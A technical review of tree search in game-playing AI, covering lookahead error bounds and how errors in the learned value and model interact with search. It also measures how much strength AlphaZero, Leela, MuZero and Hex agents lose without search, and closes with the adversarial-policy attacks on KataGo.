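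The guarantee also requires a complete search. With four actions per step, a full tree has about a million endpoints at depth 10 and about 10³⁰ at depth 50. If there are few enough states, a program can instead back up every state in turn, with computation that grows only in proportion to h. MCTS explores only part of the tree, so the formula does not apply to it directly. The formula also assumes an exact model. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) extends the analysis to errors in the model and to planners that miss the best sequence of actions.

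The formula is useless for undiscounted games such as chess and Go, because with γ = 1 the denominator is zero and γ^h stays at 1 at any search depth. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) gives a similar bound for single-agent tasks with a fixed length of H steps. The loss is at most 2Hε/h, where ε is the noise in each update of the values. For 100 steps and ε = 0.1, the bound is 20 with one-step lookahead and 2 with ten-step lookahead. If the final result can only range from −1 to +1, no policy can lose more than 2, so even the ten-step bound adds no information.

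### When training mixes search with uncorrected values

Lookahead can enlarge value errors during training, even with an exact model. A developer might choose actions by h-step lookahead, then update the value estimate V from the rewards over the next m real steps plus the old V at the end of them. Efroni and colleagues proved that the largest error can then grow by a factor of γ^m + γ^h, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.95, m = 1 and h = 2, that factor is 1.85, so one round of training can nearly double the error. This happens because the update evaluates the new policy using the old values, which the search has already improved on. They fix this by updating from the values the search computed for the states just below the root. The error then shrinks by a factor of γ^h per round, under a condition on the starting values that they show how to meet.

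Partial imitation has a similar weakness, which matters for distillation. *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) describes a walker deciding whether to cross a tightrope. Suppose a crossing is worth 1 and a fall costs 2. A hesitant policy stays off the rope and scores 0, but would fall if it stepped on. Two-step lookahead finds the plan of stepping on and then walking confidently, which scores 1. A policy that follows the search half the time will sometimes step onto the rope and then hesitate. Once on the rope, its expected score is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so it does worse than a policy that ignores the search.

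Moving part of the way toward a one-step greedy policy never has this effect if the values are exact for the current policy. One-step lookahead calculates the value of stepping onto the rope from what the hesitant policy would do once on it, so it doesn't select that step.

### Lookahead as a Newton step

The bounds do not explain why lookahead often works much better than they guarantee. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) offers an explanation based on Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations. The equation here is V = B(V), whose solution is V\*. Newton's method replaces a curve with its tangent at the current guess, solves the simpler equation for the tangent, and takes the answer as the next guess.

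For one fixed policy, a backup is a linear function of V because it involves no choice between actions. B takes the best of these linear functions at each point, and the greedy policy's line is the tangent to B at the current estimate. Solving that line's equation gives the value that the greedy policy achieves. An agent that acts greedily on V therefore achieves the value that one Newton step from V would give, without any program computing that step.

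Newton's method converges very fast once the guess is close, because the new error is roughly proportional to the square of the old one. Bertsekas illustrates this with a simple control problem. In one version, an object is at distance x from a target, a controller shifts it by u, and each step costs x² + u² with no discount. The best policy has a total cost of 1.618x², but the controller uses Kx² as its estimate of the future cost. The table gives the actual cost, as a multiple of x², for three values of K.

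| Estimate K | Cost with one-step lookahead | Cost with two-step lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.81 | 1.650 |
| 1 | 1.667 | 1.619 |
| 2 | 1.625 | 1.618 |

An estimate of 1 is wrong by 0.62, yet the resulting policy has a cost only 0.05 above that of the best one. An estimate of 0.1 is too far off for the Newton step to help, and the policy's excess cost (4.19) is larger than the original error (1.52). With K = 0, the controller never moves the object and the cost grows without limit. An extra step of lookahead first raises the estimate from 0.1 to 1.09, and the Newton step starts from that value. In Bertsekas's account, longer lookahead helps by giving the same final step a better starting point.

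When the actions are few and distinct, as in a board game, the final step to optimal play is even easier. Once V ranks the best action first in every state, the greedy policy is optimal, even if V's estimates still contain errors.

Bertsekas concludes that lookahead at deployment matters more to the quality of play than training does. His examples are AlphaZero and TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the 1990s that played much better when it simulated games from the current position before moving. The mathematics supports his conclusion for an exact search with a correct model. The conclusion seems too strong for AlphaZero, because its search examines only a small part of the tree and the trained network determines which part. Bertsekas notes that his framework would fit AlphaZero more closely if it faced an opponent whose moves it could predict perfectly.

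### Picking the best of many noisy estimates

A search compares many estimates and keeps the highest, which tends to be an overestimate. If a player has 30 equally good options and the value function's errors are independent and normally distributed, the option that looks best will appear, on average, about two standard deviations better than it is. With 1,000 options, the overestimate is more than three standard deviations. A deeper tree has more endpoints, so this bias grows with depth.

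The bias is harmless if it raises every action's estimated value equally, but it hurts performance when the network's estimates are more accurate for some actions than for others. Hallak, Dalal and colleagues found this with Atari agents in *Improve Agents without Retraining* (2021). They took agents that had learned action values without search and added a full tree search at deployment, using the game itself as an exact model. The search often lowered the agents' game scores, sometimes to the level of random play, and the drop was largest at depth one.

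In one frame of the game Breakout, the ball was falling and the paddle had to go left. The agent's action values favoured left, but a one-step search, which evaluated the states after each move, chose right. The trained agent had almost always gone left in such positions, so it had little experience of the states that follow the other moves, and the network's value estimates for those states were too high. The agent and its one-step search chose the same move only 18% of the time in Breakout and about 2% of the time in Frostbite, which has 18 actions.

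Errors in value estimates can easily make a worse action look better. Suppose the agent's usual action is worth 1.0, with a typical error of 0.1 in its estimate. The 17 other actions are each worth 0.8, with a typical error of 0.3 because the agent rarely tries them. The highest estimate among those 17 will then be about 0.8 + 1.8 × 0.3 = 1.34 on average, well above the usual action's 1.0.

Hallak and colleagues calculated how much of this advantage comes from noise and subtracted it from the scores of the unfamiliar actions. They estimated the noise from how much each action's value changed when the search looked one step further. After some tuning of the correction's size, game scores rose steadily with depth and often more than doubled at depth four. The earlier losses came from the same networks and simulator, so the extra information from looking ahead was already useful before the correction.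 The exception was Asteroids, where ordinary search already worked as well as the corrected version.

Adding search hurt the Atari agents because they had trained without it, so their networks had never learned to evaluate the states that a search reaches. The block-stacking experiments showed the reverse problem, where an agent that had trained with search failed when it was removed.

### Game trees in which deeper search is worse

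Errors can also build up as a search carries values back to the root. Nau (1982) demonstrated this in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, using a game that Judea Pearl had invented. The board is a grid of randomly placed ones and zeros. One player cuts it in half vertically and discards a half, the other does the same horizontally, and they alternate until one square remains. The player who made the last move wins if that square is a one.

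The natural evaluation counts the 1s on the remaining board and becomes much more accurate toward the end of the game. Nau still found that deeper minimax search often made correct decisions less likely. Searching deeper tended to help when seven or fewer moves were left. The longer the game, the more often an extra level of search made the choice more random, unless the search came close to the end of the game.

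A simpler case shows how minimax search can amplify evaluation errors. Suppose each position has two moves, every winning position has exactly one winning move, and the evaluation mislabels each endpoint independently 10% of the time. In a lost position, both moves lead to a win for the opponent, so a one-level search is wrong if the evaluation mislabels either endpoint, which happens 19% of the time. After two levels, the error rate is about 17% for both won and lost positions, and after four levels it is about 27%.

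This example is unusual because the errors are independent and the evaluation is no better deep in the tree than near the root. In chess, a player who is a queen ahead is usually still ahead after the next few moves, so neighbouring positions have similar values. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) reports that in earlier work such correlations were enough to remove the effect. It also summarises *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010), which concluded that the effect is strongest when there are many moves per position, when neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and when the evaluation can take only a few distinct values. The effect was not widespread in real games, but it did appear in certain parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah.

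Nguyen and Ramanujan showed that MCTS can suffer in the same way. They built artificial games in which they could set what proportion of the alternatives to the best move throw away a win. They proved that when every alternative does, more search can make decisions worse even if the evaluation is perfect. However, the proof requires an extremely large exploration constant, about 8,500 for a search of 1,000 positions with values between −1 and +1. The search would then spread its visits almost evenly regardless of the values it found. Their experiments are more relevant to practice because they produced the effect in a range of these games. Nguyen and Ramanujan also found that in 40–50% of the chess positions they sampled, more than 90% of the alternatives changed the result. Deeper search still helps chess programs, so such positions alone do not cause the problem.

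### Searching with a learned model

All the guarantees so far assume that the search tree matches what would happen. MuZero searches with a learned model instead. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how far that model can be trusted. They trained MuZero agents on Breakout and on two small control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. They then compared the reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward those actions actually earned.

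The model's predictions were nearly exact for a step or two and became worse with every further step, even for actions the agent would normally take. They were also worse for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. Models from early in training made large errors when evaluating the better policies the same agent learned later, at least in the two control tasks. Search therefore cannot find a better policy when the model gives that policy the wrong value.

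To separate the model's contribution from the value network's, He and colleagues scored the ends of the search with random play inside the model. They ran the search once with the learned policy prior and once with a prior that treated all actions alike. Without the learned prior, the search failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout. With it, the search beat the policy alone in the two control tasks, though by much less than a search with the true model did. It did not beat the policy in Breakout.

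The prior therefore not only saves time but also keeps MuZero's search close to what the agent normally does, where the model is accurate. This prevents many bad decisions, along with some good discoveries. These experiments understate what the complete program can do because they removed the value network from the search. With the value network in place, MuZero's search beat its policy in all three tasks. Still, the results are consistent with *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020), which found that planning helps MuZero mostly during learning.

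With a learned model, each extra step of lookahead still reduces the weight of errors in the value function, as in the γ^h formula, but it also adds a step of model error.

### Guessing hidden cards

In card games with hidden cards, a program may know the rules perfectly and still search the wrong game tree. A common method is to deal the hidden cards at random, search the resulting game as if all cards were face up, repeat this for many deals, and choose the move with the best average result. The tree is wrong because, in each deal, the search chooses the player's later moves using knowledge of cards the player cannot see.

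Suppose a player can stop now with a 60% chance of winning, or continue and then guess which of two equally likely hands the opponent holds. A right guess wins and a wrong one loses, so continuing wins 50% of the time. But the search evaluates each randomly sampled deal with the opponent's hand visible, so it always picks the right guess. It therefore scores continuing as a certain win and chooses it over stopping. Sampling more deals doesn't help, because continuing scores 100% in each one.

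Researchers call this error strategy fusion because it combines plans for different deals into one plan that no player could follow. It probably contributes to results like those in *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani, 2026). In that study, a search that guessed the hidden cards won at most 26% of Gin Rummy games against a rule-based expert, while the same search won up to 85% when it could see them. Much of that gap must come from the advantage of seeing the opponent's hand.

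### Which errors a search repairs, leaves alone or exploits

Move A from the earlier example looks good until the opponent's best reply. Search corrects the network's error if it tries that reply, the model predicts the result correctly, and the network rates the resulting position about right. Search can also correct the error by reaching the end of the game, where the program no longer needs an estimate.

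Search doesn't correct the error if the network also overrates the position after the reply. This is likely when the network misjudges a whole type of position and the search can't reach any position outside that type. The error can also remain if the network gives the reply a very low prior, because a short search may never try it. If the network overrates every option by the same amount, search doesn't correct the values, but the options were already ranked correctly.

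Suppose instead that the network correctly rates A below B, but overrates some unusual positions reachable from A because nothing like them came up in training. A player that doesn't search chooses B without evaluating those positions. A search that reaches them may carry their high values back to the root and wrongly switch to A, and a larger search is more likely to reach them. In a two-player game, the opponent's moves give some protection that an agent acting alone lacks, because a single reply that leads to a correctly rated position is enough to bring A's score back down.

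If V is the exact value of some policy the agent could follow, and the model is also exact, then acting on h-step lookahead is never worse than following that policy, even if V is far from V\*. Learned value functions don't meet this condition exactly. They come closest in the situations they were trained on, which is a reason to train with the same kind of search the system will use later. When Hallak and colleagues trained new Atari agents with tree search from the start, they needed no correction for noise, and agents that searched to depth four outscored those that searched to depth one in all five games they reported.

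## How much strength is lost when search is switched off

Search can correct a network's errors or exploit them, so the strength lost by switching it off has to be measured. The cleanest method is to run one trained network with and without search against the same opponents. Ruoss and colleagues did this for AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, in a tournament that also included their own searchless transformers and Stockfish, the engine that had labelled the transformers' training data.

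### Chess engines with and without their search

Each pair of the eleven players played 400 games from a standard collection of openings. The policy-only players played the network's most probable move, and the value-only players used a one-step value lookup. The searching versions of AlphaZero and Leela ran 400 simulations per move with the same networks. The table leaves out two smaller transformers.

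| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1777 | 56.1% | 4.5 ms |
| AlphaZero, value only | 1992 | 82.0% | 127 ms |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% | 293 ms |
| Leela, policy only | 2292 | 88.6% | 4.3 ms |
| Leela, value only | 2418 | 95.9% | 117 ms |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% | 116 ms |
| Searchless transformer, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% | 57 ms |
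| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | 2711 | 99.8% | 1,525 ms |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | 2935 | 100.0% | 1,501 ms |

Without search, AlphaZero is 693 Elo points weaker when it plays from its policy and 478 points weaker when it plays from its values. For Leela, the losses are 566 and 440 points, respectively. By the usual Elo formula, AlphaZero with search would score about 98% against its own policy. The smallest of the four gaps, Leela's 440 points, corresponds to a score of about 93%.

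The size of the gap depends on the opponents. Ruoss and colleagues also entered the three versions of Leela on the website Lichess, where they played almost entirely against other programs. Their ratings there were 2224, 2318 and 2620, which put the policy 396 points behind the search, compared with 566 in the tournament. Each version played fewer than 50 games on Lichess, so these ratings are much less precise than the tournament's.

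The value lookup beat the policy in both engines, by 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela. But Leela's lookup takes as long as its 400-simulation search, so an operator would have no reason to use it unless the program evaluated the legal moves in parallel.

A better network can make up for much of the strength lost without search. Leela's value lookup came within 52 points of AlphaZero with 400 simulations, but Leela's network still benefited greatly from search.

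The transformer was rated 412 points below Stockfish when Stockfish played using the same procedure that had labelled the training data. That procedure spends 50 milliseconds on every legal move, including moves Stockfish would normally discard at once, so the gap understates how well Stockfish can play with the same computation. When Stockfish could divide a similar total time freely among the moves, it was rated 2935, which is 636 points above the transformer.

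Larger networks reduced the gap, though with diminishing returns. Increasing the network from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and then doubling its size added another 40. Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether even larger networks would close the remaining gap.

### Why the transformer rates 2895 against people

On Lichess, the same transformer reached a blitz rating of 2895 in 174 games against humans, but 2299 in 228 games against bots. This 596-point difference is larger than the gap between the transformer and its teacher.

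Part of the gap between the transformer's ratings against humans and against bots may come from the rating system. Most people on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two groups form nearly separate pools, and the same rating may reflect a different strength in each. People also tend to resign when they are clearly losing, while bots play on, which gives the transformer more chances to spoil a won game.

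Ruoss and colleagues' remaining explanation is that bots punish tactical mistakes more reliably than people do. Players of National Master level and above reviewed the games for them and described the transformer's style as aggressive, with frequent sacrifices and moves that set the opponent difficult problems even when other moves were objectively better. This style works well against people in fast games. In most of the losses to bots, a single tactical blunder explained the result. In one game, the transformer captured a pawn with its bishop and lost a piece to a pawn advance.

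In another game, the transformer gave up a rook for a knight and rated its position as better, while Stockfish's evaluation differed sharply. On its next turn, the transformer's evaluation reversed and agreed with Stockfish's. A search that looked ahead to this later position would have produced the corrected estimate before the sacrifice.

Ruoss and colleagues describe the rating of 2895 as grandmaster level. Miłosz and colleagues avoid that label and write "master". They point out that online ratings are well above over-the-board tournament ratings for players of equal strength, and that nobody has tested a searchless network at classical time controls, which give players hours to think.

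### Won games and repeated positions

The transformer switched between winning plans partly because its training labels gave every forced mate the same value, and also because it had no record of its earlier moves. Each extra move brought a small chance of a mistake, so a won game could end in a draw or even a loss.

Repetition caused a similar problem. A chess game can end in a draw when the same position occurs three times, but the transformer's input describes only the current position. The researchers added a check that sets a move's value to 50% if it would complete a third repetition. This stops the program from repeating by accident on the next move, but it does not help the transformer detect that the opponent will be able to force a repetition a few moves later.

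Some of these failures have causes other than the absence of search. The Leela network that Miłosz and colleagues studied receives the last seven positions as well as the current one, with markers for repetitions. Better labels could also distinguish a short mate from a long one. Search would still help, because it can follow a line to checkmate or to a repeated position before the program plays it.

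### The loss grows with the length of the combination

Miłosz and colleagues measured how the accuracy of searchless play falls as the required calculation gets longer. They tested a Leela transformer with 191 million parameters and a searchless rating of about 2374 on positions where the player to move can force checkmate within a set number of moves. The test included 20,000 positions for each length up to four moves and 4,465 for five. To solve a position, at every turn the network had to choose a move that kept the forced mate.

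| Length of the forced mate | Solved without search |
|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 98.8% |
| 3 moves | 92.6% |
| 4 moves | 77.2% |
| 5 moves | 58.0% |

Longer mates require more correct moves, but this explains only a little of the decline. A network that solves 98.8% of two-move mates gets each move right about 99.4% of the time. At that rate it would complete 97% of five-move mates, so the individual moves must be harder to find when the mate is further away. If a five-move mate becomes about as hard as a typical four-move mate once the first move is right, the network finds the first move only about 75% of the time (0.580/0.772).

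A search program can use more computation to find a longer mate, while the network passes every position through the same 15 layers. The final layers may be partly responsible for the limit, since a smaller Leela network sometimes computes a winning move internally and then outputs a different one.

The network's accuracy also falls on puzzles that people find hard. It solved 93.9% of a random sample of 100,000 Lichess puzzles but 60.0% of those rated 2400 or above. A puzzle's rating reflects how often people solve it.

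### More puzzles solved, fewer games won

The self-play training described earlier, in which the network practised without search, recovered very little of the lost strength. After 2,000 training steps, the best version gained 16.6 Elo points, plus or minus 8.3. It won 361 games against the original network, lost 321 and drew 318. Miłosz and colleagues caution that they picked this version from many, which probably overstates the gain. The same version's accuracy on four-move mates rose more noticeably, from 77.2% to 81.1%.

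The gain is far smaller than the 566 points that 400 simulations added to another Leela network's policy. However, the run lasted only 2,000 steps, so the experiment does not show how strong searchless play could become with much longer training.

The researchers also trained a copy of the network directly on puzzle solutions, for the same number of steps. It solved 96.8% of the test puzzles, three percentage points more than the original, and 68.0% of the hard ones, eight points more. But it was 258 Elo points weaker. In 1,000 games against the original, it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730.

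Miłosz and colleagues attribute the drop to training on a fixed set of positions that differ from those the network reaches in its own games. Unlike puzzles, which always contain a winning idea, most positions in a real game call for a sound move that wins nothing immediately. The network may have learned to look for combinations even in positions that had none, although the experiment did not test this.

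In an even more extreme case, a network trained by self-play with a strong reward for spreading probability over many moves still solved 83.1% of 10,000 puzzles, but it lost 933 of 1,000 games to the original.

The ChessBench puzzle scores alone therefore understate how far the transformer falls short of AlphaZero with search. The transformer solved 95.4% of the puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with search, but was 171 Elo points weaker in games. Leela's policy was about as strong as the transformer but solved only 88.6% of the puzzles.

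### Go and the exchange rate in Hex

The largest reported gap comes from Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports a tournament that included AlphaGo Zero both with and without search. The full program, with five seconds per move, was rated 5,185, while the raw network, which played its highest-probability move without search, was rated 3,055.

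A difference of 2,130 points would mean that the raw network wins about one game in 200,000. That is too rare to measure by playing the two against each other, so the figure depends on results against programs of intermediate strength. The raw network was still a strong player, rated only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, and that version used search on 176 graphics processors.

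The Go gap is three to five times as large as the gaps in chess, but the comparison exaggerates the difference between the games, partly because AlphaGo Zero searched for much longer. A smaller version of its network ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, or 20,000 in five seconds at the same rate. The larger network in the tournament was presumably slower, but it still had time for far more than the 400 simulations in the chess tests. Chess also has many draws, which keep ratings closer together.

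More training can compensate for less search, and *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured by how much. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with a search of 64 nodes per move. He then tested saved versions of the 9×9 agents with searches of 1 to 512 nodes. Each tenfold increase in training compute made up for about a fifteenfold cut in test-time compute, down to a single node, which means no lookahead.

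At this rate, an agent without its 64-fold search needs about 34 times as much training to play equally well, because 15^1.536 is about 64 and 10^1.536 is about 34. Suppose the original training used as much compute as a million moves with search. The additional training would use as much as 33 million such moves. Switching off search would save that much compute after about 34 million moves, assuming the network stays the same size.

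The same figures give a rough estimate of how much strength search adds in Hex. Ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points for agents well short of perfect play. By the exchange rate between training compute and search, going from 64 nodes to one would lower such agents' ratings by roughly 770 points, in the same range as AlphaZero's drop in chess.

Jones had expected test-time compute to improve play much less than the same amount of training compute, and was surprised that one could replace the other at close to an even rate. He explains that search (direct optimization) has to find a good move in only one position, while training (amortized optimization) has to improve the network across the whole range of positions that may come up.

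The rate at which training compute can replace search may not be the same in larger games. The program MoHex can play Hex perfectly on a board as small as 9×9, and Jones's best agents matched it when they used search. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but it cites only Jones for the trade-off between training and search.

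### Where MuZero loses little

Outside chess and Go, the losses are often much smaller. Hamrick and colleagues studied planning in MuZero by training agents on eight tasks and varying where the agents used search. They scaled the scores so that 0% is an untrained agent and 100% is the full program, which searches both in training and at test time.

Without search at test time, agents trained with only one-step lookahead reached a median of 46.7%. Using deep search only to produce training targets raised this to 68.5%, and using it only to choose actions during training raised it to 66.7%. Using it for both raised the median to 90.3%. Most of the benefit of search therefore remained in the network after training.

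The median hides large differences between tasks. Scores in the table are in each task's own units.

| Task | With search | Without search | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero (Atari game) | 29,917 | 29,970 | 100.3% |
| Minipacman (simplified maze game) | 310 | 300 | 96.8% |
| Cheetah (simulated running) | 886 | 840 | 94.8% |
| Ms. Pacman (Atari game) | 45,347 | 41,960 | 92.5% |
| Sokoban (puzzles solved) | 97% | 85% | 88.1% |
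| Humanoid (simulated standing) | 788 | 692 | 87.7% |
| Go on a 9×9 board (games won) | 72% | 40% | 55.5% |
| Acrobot (balancing a double pendulum) | 620 | 203 | 32.6% |

Without search, the agent failed five times as often in Sokoban, leaving 15% of puzzles unsolved instead of 3%, which is a larger loss than the 88.1% share suggests. In Go, the drop from 72% to 40% against a program of strong amateur level is equivalent to about 230 Elo points. With search on, MuZero had used only 150 simulations per move on this small board.

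Some of these losses may come from how the agents chose actions. Without search, they sampled each action from the policy's probabilities, so they sometimes took an action that the network had given a low probability. An agent that always took the most probable action might have lost less strength.

Adding more search to the trained agents did not help much either. Hamrick and colleagues tested seven of the tasks, all except Go, with up to 625 simulations per action. With 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the usual search. Replacing MuZero's learned model with the real simulator improved on the usual search by only about two points.

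The kind of search mattered far more. Breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper, caused a severe drop in performance at any budget. It ignored the policy and chose the action with the highest value. Sokoban has five actions, so five steps of this search amount to a one-step value lookup. With that lookup, the agent did much worse than when it followed its policy alone, although in chess the lookup had beaten the policy. The likely cause was poor value estimates for actions the policy rarely takes. Errors in the learned model were not the cause, because the result was just as bad with the real simulator.

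The best way to run a network without search therefore differs between systems. Using the value estimates makes a chess engine stronger when its search is switched off, but doing so in Sokoban would have ruined MuZero's play.

### A card game in which policies beat a search

In Gin Rummy, three policies trained by Kelidari and colleagues won 66%, 69% and 69% of their games against the search that guesses the hidden cards, when the search ran 60 simulated continuations per move. Against the fixed rule-based expert, the best policy won 34% of games, compared with 26% for the search at its largest setting of 120 continuations. The policy chose a move in 0.0003 seconds, while the search took one to two seconds with 60 continuations.

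This result shows that a learned policy can beat a small search that plans as if it will know the hidden cards. Kelidari and colleagues note that methods which search over what each player could know avoid this error and would be a stronger comparison. The result does not measure the loss from switching off a search, because the search used no trained network and the policies had learned from self-play without any search.

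The policies also did not learn everything that a better search could have found. The search did far better when it could see the opponent's hand, but when Kelidari and colleagues gave a learning agent the same cards as an extra input, its win rate did not improve (24.7%, compared with 25.5% without them).

### What separates the two groups of tasks

In tasks where switching off search loses much strength, the right action often depends on small details that change what happens several steps later. In chess, moving one pawn can turn a mate in five into a losing sacrifice, but a network that generalizes from similar cases treats the two positions almost identically. A search distinguishes them by playing out the moves. In simulated running, by contrast, similar postures usually call for similar forces, so what the network learned from one posture applies to others like it.

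The loss of strength also depends on how much harm a single mistake does. A running agent that pushes slightly too hard can correct itself a moment later. A chess player who loses a piece may never recover, especially against an opponent that calculates well, and a wrong push in Sokoban can make the puzzle unsolvable. When mistakes are this hard to undo, small differences in move accuracy lead to large differences in results.

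The loss of strength can also be small because the search was weak. Chess engines search with exact rules and a value network accurate enough to make deeper search informative. In contrast, MuZero's model becomes less accurate with each imagined step, and the Gin Rummy search planned with knowledge it would not have in actual play. Switching off searches like the latter two reduces strength only slightly, but a better search might still have improved play considerably.

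The type of task doesn't reliably predict how much strength is lost. Hamrick and colleagues included Sokoban because people regard it as a test of planning, yet the agent kept most of its score there when it used the policy alone. The largest loss among the eight tasks was on Acrobot, which has no opponent and looks like a routine control problem, possibly because a double pendulum is unstable when upright, so small errors grow quickly. Training without search-guided actions had also failed on Acrobot, which suggests that a good policy for it was hard to learn.

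## Unfamiliar and adversarial situations

A rating averages over many games, and most positions in those games resemble the network's training data. Switching off search can weaken play more in positions that don't resemble it. Search works out the results of each move correctly even in a new position, whereas a player without search depends on how well its training generalizes.

### Chess with a shuffled starting position

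Chess960, also called Fischer random chess, is chess with the back-rank pieces shuffled at the start, which makes memorized openings useless. Ruoss and colleagues tested their smallest transformer, with nine million parameters, against bots on Lichess, where it reached a blitz rating of 2054 in ordinary chess and 1539 in Chess960. The Chess960 rating is amateur level. In a later test on the same site, a Chess960 rating of 1571 was better than only 42.9% of players.

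Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, attribute this 515-point fall in Lichess rating to the largest transformer, but Ruoss and colleagues measured it only on the smallest. The fall is not an exact measure of lost strength, because Lichess rates each variant separately.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, ran a better-controlled test. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on ChessBench's best-move labels and matched it against five weakened versions of Stockfish, with 100 games per pair. In ordinary chess, the transformer came third of the six players. In Chess960 it came fifth, and its rating fell by between 224 and 253 points relative to each version of Stockfish. Full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both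 sides in the Chess960 games, so the transformer still did worse after the opening.

Yet the same transformer's Lichess rating hardly differed between the two games, at 1550 in ordinary chess and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on familiar patterns and memorized openings, so they lose strength in Chess960 as the network does, while Stockfish searches both games the same way. This explanation fits the results, but neither experiment tested the same network with search added, so the experiments don't show how much of the lost strength search would recover.

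The network's skill transferred better to some unfamiliar positions than to others. Mészáros and colleagues removed from the training data every position that can arise only after a pawn promotes, such as one with three white queens. The transformer still solved 54.7% of puzzles with such positions, against 58.8% of ordinary ones. It did far worse on artificial boards where White had up to 15 knights, making a legal move 90.2% of the time but choosing Stockfish's preferred move only 2% of the time. What it had learned about how the pieces move mostly transferred to these boards, but its ability to choose good moves did not.

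Lomasov and colleagues looked for the same weakness inside the large transformer from ChessBench. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activations, to recognise strategic features such as a knight on a strong outpost. The best probe for outposts was right 83.6% of the time in ordinary chess and 72.4% in Chess960. Across all features and methods, accuracy fell by 1 to 12 percentage points. This is weak evidence about the network, because the probes were also trained only on ordinary positions and their own failure to transfer might explain the drop.

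### Value errors in rarely visited states

AlphaZero's training has a similar gap, which researchers can measure exactly in very small games. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe and compared its value estimate with the true result in every legal state. The program played perfectly with search, but its value network was badly wrong in many states, sometimes confidently predicting a loss where the player to move had a forced win. The errors were largest in states that the program had rarely or never visited during training.

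Good play seldom leads to these states, so the program loses no games because of the errors, and Grupen and colleagues conclude that search was masking them. An opponent who plays strangely can still lead the game into these states.

The policy and the value estimate also contradicted each other. In one position, the policy picked a move that won at once while the value network predicted a loss. AlphaZero's training permits this because it penalizes errors in the policy and errors in the value separately, with no term for consistency between them. To measure the disagreement, Grupen and colleagues turned the values of the positions after each move into a second policy,

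π_v(a|s) = exp(v(s_a)) / Σ_b exp(v(s_b)),

where s_a is the state after action a. They then calculated KL(π_p ‖ π_v), where π_p is AlphaZero's usual policy.

This measure is flawed because it does not reach zero when both policies are right. Suppose one of five moves wins (+1) and the other four lose (−1). Even with exact values, π_v gives the winning move a probability of only 0.65. The disagreement is therefore 0.43 for a policy that correctly gives that move a probability of 1. This may explain why a version of AlphaZero trained from random starting positions still had a high disagreement score, although its values were accurate almost everywhere.

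Grupen and colleagues proposed two changes to training and called the combination VISA-VIS. In the first, the program sometimes chooses its training moves from π_v instead of from the search, so it visits states that it estimates to have high value and learns how they turn out. In the second, the program generates symmetric versions of each state by rotating, mirroring and swapping colours, and adds to the training data the version whose estimated value differs most from the original's.

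In tic-tac-toe, the changes cut the average squared error in the states that tested generalization from 1.44 to 0.64. For two larger games, Grupen and colleagues searched for states with large value errors by forcing a trained AlphaZero to play the moves it rated worst. They found more than 10,000 such endgame states in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and more than 50,000 in Connect Four.

| Average over the states found | AlphaZero | VISA-VIS |
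|---|---|---|
| Squared value error, 4×4 tic-tac-toe | 2.63 | 1.20 |
| Squared value error, Connect Four | 2.36 | 1.29 |
| Policy-value disagreement, 4×4 tic-tac-toe | 1.41 | 0.33 |
| Policy-value disagreement, Connect Four | 0.98 | 0.43 |

These reductions are large, but the remaining errors are severe. Predicting a draw (a value of zero) in every state would give a squared error of at most 1, so VISA-VIS did worse on these states than that constant guess.

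### Two attacks on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to seek out such weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which trains by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. These attackers learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could feed any position to its network and use the output to predict its replies, but they had no access to the network's internal numbers.

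The first attack worked against KataGo playing without search. That version is about as strong as one of the top 100 players in Europe, yet the attacker won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training used. The attack exploited the computer rules KataGo was using, under which play stops when both sides pass and an area counts for a player only if it contains no enemy stones. KataGo passed while a few hopeless enemy stones remained in its territory, and the attacker then passed too and won on points.

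A search needs to look only two moves ahead to find this loss, because the game ends there and the rules determine the result. With eight visits per move (a visit is roughly one simulation), KataGo lost 15% of games to an attacker that assumed KataGo was not searching. But it lost 88% to an attacker that simulated KataGo's search exactly, so a very small search was not a dependable defence.

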